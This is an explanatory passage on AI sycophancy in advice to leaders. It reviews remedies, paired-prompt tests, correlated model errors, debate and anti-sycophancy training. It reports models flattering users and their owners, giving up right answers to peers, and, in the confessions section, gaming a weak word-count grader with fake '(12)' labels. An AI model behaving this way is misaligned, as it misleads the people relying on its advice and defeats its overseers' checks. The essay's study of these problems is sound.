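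Part of the gap between questions and assertions comes from how sycophancy was measured, since an answer can't agree too much with an opinion nobody has stated. The team's test of remedies is more informative because every prompt in it began as an assertion. The table compares each remedy with no remedy, using results calculated from the paper's estimates. The last row comes from a separate comparison that used only first-person assertions.

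| Remedy | Odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| One model rephrases the assertion as a question and another answers it | Divided by 5.4 |
| The same model rephrases the assertion and answers it | Divided by 2.6 |
| An instruction to answer "without being sycophantic" | Divided by 1.9 |
| The model changes "I" to "the user" before answering | Divided by 1.3 |

Rephrasing therefore worked better than telling the model not to flatter. But the experiment used single exchanges about hobbies, health and relationships, with no correct answers, so it can't show that the less sycophantic advice was more accurate. Most scores were also low to begin with (the median was 1).

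Sounding unsure doesn't protect a user either. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. Agreement was 27 points higher when the user ended a claim with "maybe?" than with "right?". This seems to contradict what Dubois and colleagues found about certainty. But when the user said "I've settled on" a name and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement was 24 points higher than for a neutral question, with an increase in 105 of the 106 models. The effect of certainty depends on how the user expresses it, so it is safer to express no preference.

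### A procedure for the leader

These findings suggest a routine for important decisions. Several of its steps have evidence behind them, though nobody seems to have tested the whole.

The leader should write down their own view first, as TechTarget recommends, and keep it out of the conversation. They should open a new session with memory switched off, because a stored profile of the user tends to make the model agree more.

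The prompt should list the options without favouring one. In TechTarget's example, a prompt that begins "explain why divestment is correct" assumes the answer. A neutral version would ask the model to compare keeping, restructuring and selling the division, and to say what evidence would decide between them. The prompt also shouldn't reveal whose plan it is, because a model may defer to a plan that carries the ministry's name and rate the same plan lower if it seems to come from a rival.

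Before revealing any preference, the leader should ask the model for the strongest objection to the plan and the probability that it will achieve a stated result by a stated date. Someone can later score that probability against the outcome. If the leader then reveals a preference and the estimate rises from 35% to 60%, but the reply contains no new facts, the leader should keep the 35% estimate.

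Arguing with the model is risky because it may give in. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Kim and Khashabi found in 2025 that a rebuttal sways models more when it comes as a follow-up in a conversation than when they see the same arguments side by side. A leader who disagrees with an answer can instead paste both arguments into a new session, without names, and ask which is stronger.

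Another technique is to have the model consider what it would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite. Bhalla and Gligorić found that this brought sycophancy close to zero in six models while leaving them responsive to real evidence. A direct instruction to avoid sycophancy helped only moderately and sometimes backfired.

Leaders who find blunt answers hard to take can ask for tact, as long as they ask for the verdict first. When Isley and colleagues only prompted models to be more receptive to the user's perspective, the models could become more deferential too. When they first anchored each model to its own independent judgement, its replies became more receptive and kept that judgement.

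Finally, someone has to check the facts. The leader can ask the model which facts, if wrong, would reverse its advice, and have an aide look those up in the original documents. If a small change in expected growth would turn a "buy" into a "don't buy", the recommendation depends on a guess about growth.

An office can build part of this routine into its software by having one model rewrite whatever the leader types as a question before passing it to a second model for advice. A careless remark is then less likely to reach the second model. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rephrasing can subtly change the user's meaning, so the leader should see the rewritten question.

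### A paired-prompt test

An office can also measure how much its model's advice depends on the user's opinion. Suppose it submits 100 plans three times each, in separate sessions, changing only the sentence that states the user's opinion. If the model endorses 82 plans when the user favours them, 55 when the user is neutral and 31 when the user opposes them, the 51-point gap between the first and last figures measures that dependence.

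If the model never shifts its verdict away from the user's opinion, it endorses 31 plans and rejects 18 whatever the user thinks. For the other 51, its verdict matches the user's opinion. The leader can give some weight to the first 49 verdicts and should look elsewhere for advice on the rest.

The neutral figure of 55 is not a reliable measure of the model's honest opinion, because another neutral wording might have produced 45 or 65. When Parikh asked about the same choices in three neutral ways, the average share of "yes" answers was 31%, 48% or 71%, depending on the wording. Comparing the favourable and unfavourable prompts avoids this problem because neither serves as a baseline.

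The neutral answers may also be wrong. Suppose half of the 100 plans are good. A model that endorses 45 good plans and 10 bad ones is a useful adviser, while one that endorses 28 good and 27 bad is little better than a coin toss. Yet both endorse 55 plans and could have the same 51-point gap. To tell them apart, the office should test the model on plans whose results it already knows, preferably unpublished ones, since the model may have read about published plans. It should also repeat some identical prompts to see how much the answers vary by chance.

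### Second opinions from other models

A second model is easy to consult, but it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, mostly answering questions with ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

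Models from the same company made more similar errors, which is easy to guard against. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, and this is harder to avoid because a leader wants accurate models. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

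Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors were unrelated, an answer they agreed on would be wrong only 2% of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. Both are then right on 70% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 6%, so an agreed answer is wrong about 8% of the time (6/76). A second opinion is still worth having, since one model alone is wrong 20% of the time. Disagreement also shows the leader which questions to investigate. The models disagree on 24% of questions, and each is right on only 42% of those.

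*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that an office could apply to its own past questions. The measure is the number of questions on which two models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number on which at least one is wrong. For example, if at least one model is wrong on 30 questions and both give the same wrong answer on 6 of them, the figure is 20%. Among pairs of accurate models, the office should prefer a pair with a low figure.

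Consulting more models can't remove the errors they all share. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it compared got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer.

Models also share a tendency to side with the user, so asking five models the same slanted question will probably produce five slanted answers. Using one model to check another's facts is also unreliable. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

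### Debate, and disagreement on demand

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that only the debaters could read, and a program checked the debaters' quotations against the text. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate did better than hearing one model argue for an answer assigned at random. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, debate also did better than letting the judge answer alone, but results on other tasks were mixed.

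Many systems described as "debate" are looser, with several models reading one another's answers and revising their own. Choi, Zhu and Li reported in *Debate or Vote* (2025) that majority voting accounted for most of the improvement credited to such discussion. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found that models sometimes gave up right answers for a peer's wrong ones, which suggests that models can be sycophantic toward each other.

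A leader would do better to have two models argue opposite sides and require them to use quotations that an aide can check. This suits a long intelligence file the leader has no time to read. But the judges in these experiments had no stake in the answer, and a leader who wants one side to win may declare it the winner anyway.

A leader can also instruct a single model to disagree. A Small Wars Journal article proposes a "Chief Skeptic" that would compare competing explanations, require probabilities and request missing data. The article applies the idea to past disasters such as Challenger, where the right objections are already known, and reports no test.

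A model told to object will find something to say against any plan, as a human devil's advocate would, so only the content of its objections can be informative. An office could test whether the objections are informative by planting a serious fault in 20 of 40 old plans. If the model names the planted fault in 14 of the 20, it is finding real problems. If it also calls 19 of the 20 unaltered plans fatally flawed, the leader should read its objections and ignore its verdicts.

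Some of the disagreement that models now offer without instructions seems to be triggered by wording. In Parikh's main comparison, newer models tended to agree less often when the user added "right?" than when the user asked neutrally. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often, but it agreed 48 points more often when the user claimed to have settled on the option. Both prompts show that the user wants agreement, so a model that was judging the choice independently would have treated them alike. A leader who tested this model by asking "This plan will work, right?" could easily overestimate its independence.

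### Training against sycophancy

Developers have been trying to train sycophancy out of models for several years. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reported that training models on artificial examples made them less likely to repeat a user's opinion or accept an incorrect sum.

In consistency training, the developer records how the model answers a plain question, adds a hint such as "I like answer A", and trains the model to respond as it did without the hint. Irpan, Turner and colleagues tried this on five Google models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). After this training, Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%, and its general accuracy rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2% but lost about one point of general accuracy.

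Two other methods harmed Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on answers from an older model cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it slightly more sycophantic. A method that rewards the plain answer over the hinted one lowered its resistance from 86.0% to 73.0%, although it had worked best on the smallest model. A developer can't assume that a remedy that works on a small model will help a large one.

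These tests used only wrong suggestions, so a model could pass them by ignoring the user entirely. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested two small models with right hints as well as wrong ones. After each of four forms of consistency training, right hints had generally lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This makes sense because ignoring the hint is always the best way to satisfy the training.

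Gupta and colleagues trained the models with hints placed before the question, and they also found that the training usually worked much less well when the hint was somewhere else. When the hint came at the very end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful agreement. If larger models behave the same way, a leader who adds an opinion at the end of a long briefing may get little benefit from the training.

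Another risk is that a model trained against sycophancy will contradict users needlessly. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* describes training four small models to keep correct answers when a user objects without evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 33 percentage points less often after training, but it also became 49 to 54 percentage points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given real evidence. Such a model might repeat its mistake even after a minister showed it a document with the correct answer. Qwen3 8B, which had given in least before training, gave in more often afterwards on all four sets of questions. Training the models both to resist unsupported objections and to accept real evidence reduced the conflict between the two, but every model still failed to improve at both on at least one set.

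A developer could instead reward the two skills separately. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) used separate rewards for resisting pressure, following the evidence, staying consistent, avoiding agreement and getting the facts right. Sycophancy fell by up to 17 points on a test that used a kind of pressure absent from the training. The reward for avoiding agreement needs monitoring, because users are sometimes right.

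Attempts to fix the preference model, which determines which answers training rewards, have had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes erasing the internal pattern that separates agreement from disagreement with the user. In one preference model, the rate of switching from a correct answer to the user's wrong one fell from 54.5% to 30.2% on one test. In a different model, on a different test, it rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

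The order of training matters too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that consistency training amplified sycophancy in models that researchers had deliberately made sycophantic, probably because the method copies the model's existing answers, including its flattery. The paper advises developers to reduce sycophancy first and to test again after consistency training.

### Rewarding a separate confession

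OpenAI has tried rewarding a model for admitting what it did wrong. After answering, the model writes a separate report, called a "confession", that lists what a good answer should have done and whether its own answer did so. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty. The model also keeps whatever reward it earned for the original answer, even if it cheated to get it, whereas few leaders would let an aide who admitted to flattery keep a bonus earned that way.

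Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why confessions might work even if the grader is easy to fool. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. A dishonest confession might also fool the grader half the time, but in an honest one the model can point to the trick, so the grader can probably verify it more than half the time. An honest confession would then earn more reward on average than a dishonest one.

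In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words for a grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader caught fewer and fewer of these failures. The model's confessions became nearly 100% accurate, even though the same weak grader judged them.

A model may be less likely to confess to sycophancy than to a false word count. Barak and colleagues found that models are less likely to confess when they are confused, and a model that gives a user's opinion too much weight may have no deliberate deception to admit. They also tested whether confessions help a monitor detect that a hint or bias influenced an answer, a task close to detecting sycophancy. In many cases, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the model's written reasoning. A confession also comes after the advice, so it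 helps only if the leader reads it before acting.

### Tests that outsiders run

Outsiders can now test models with Parikh's test, which costs about a dollar per model and needs no AI judge because a program counts the answers that begin with "yes". But developers could train their models on requests like those in a fixed public test. A model might then score well by reacting to "right?" and still give in to a user who says "maybe?". Parikh recommends new wordings for each release.

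The training experiments suggest other requirements for a good test. It should include users who are right, or a model can pass by never agreeing. It should place the user's opinion at different points in the prompt and supply real evidence in some cases. It should score the verdict separately from the tone, so that a polite "no" doesn't count as flattery.

The tester must be independent of whoever might want a good score. The UK's AI Security Institute is separate from the companies whose models Dubois and colleagues tested, but it is part of the British government, so it would be a less independent judge of a model that advises British ministers.

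### When the leader owns the model

A leader who controls a model's training or system prompt could undo every measure above, perhaps without meaning to. For example, if the leader complains that the model is negative, an employee might add an instruction to be constructive, making the next answer more pleasant. Grok's praise of Elon Musk shows that a model can also favour its owner when nobody admits to having intended it.

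A leader who owns an AI model and wants honest advice from it needs other people to test it. An outside auditor should write the test prompts and keep them secret. The auditor should test the leader's version of the model, with its system prompt and stored memory, because the public version may behave differently. The auditor should submit the same plans through the leader's account and an anonymous one, and repeat the test after every update. If the model endorses 78 of 100 plans for the leader but only 52 for the anonymous account, something in the leader's account or its settings has changed the advice.

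The auditor also needs a record of changes to the system prompt and training, kept where the owner can't edit it. The auditor should report to a body the owner doesn't control, such as an independent board or a legislature. The leader can also ask important questions anonymously, using a model from a company they have no power over. That model may share many of the first one's factual errors, but the leader's staff haven't trained or instructed it.

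An owner can still dismiss the auditor or ignore the results. The board can at least see a dismissal, whereas a new line in a system prompt may be visible only to the employee who wrote it.
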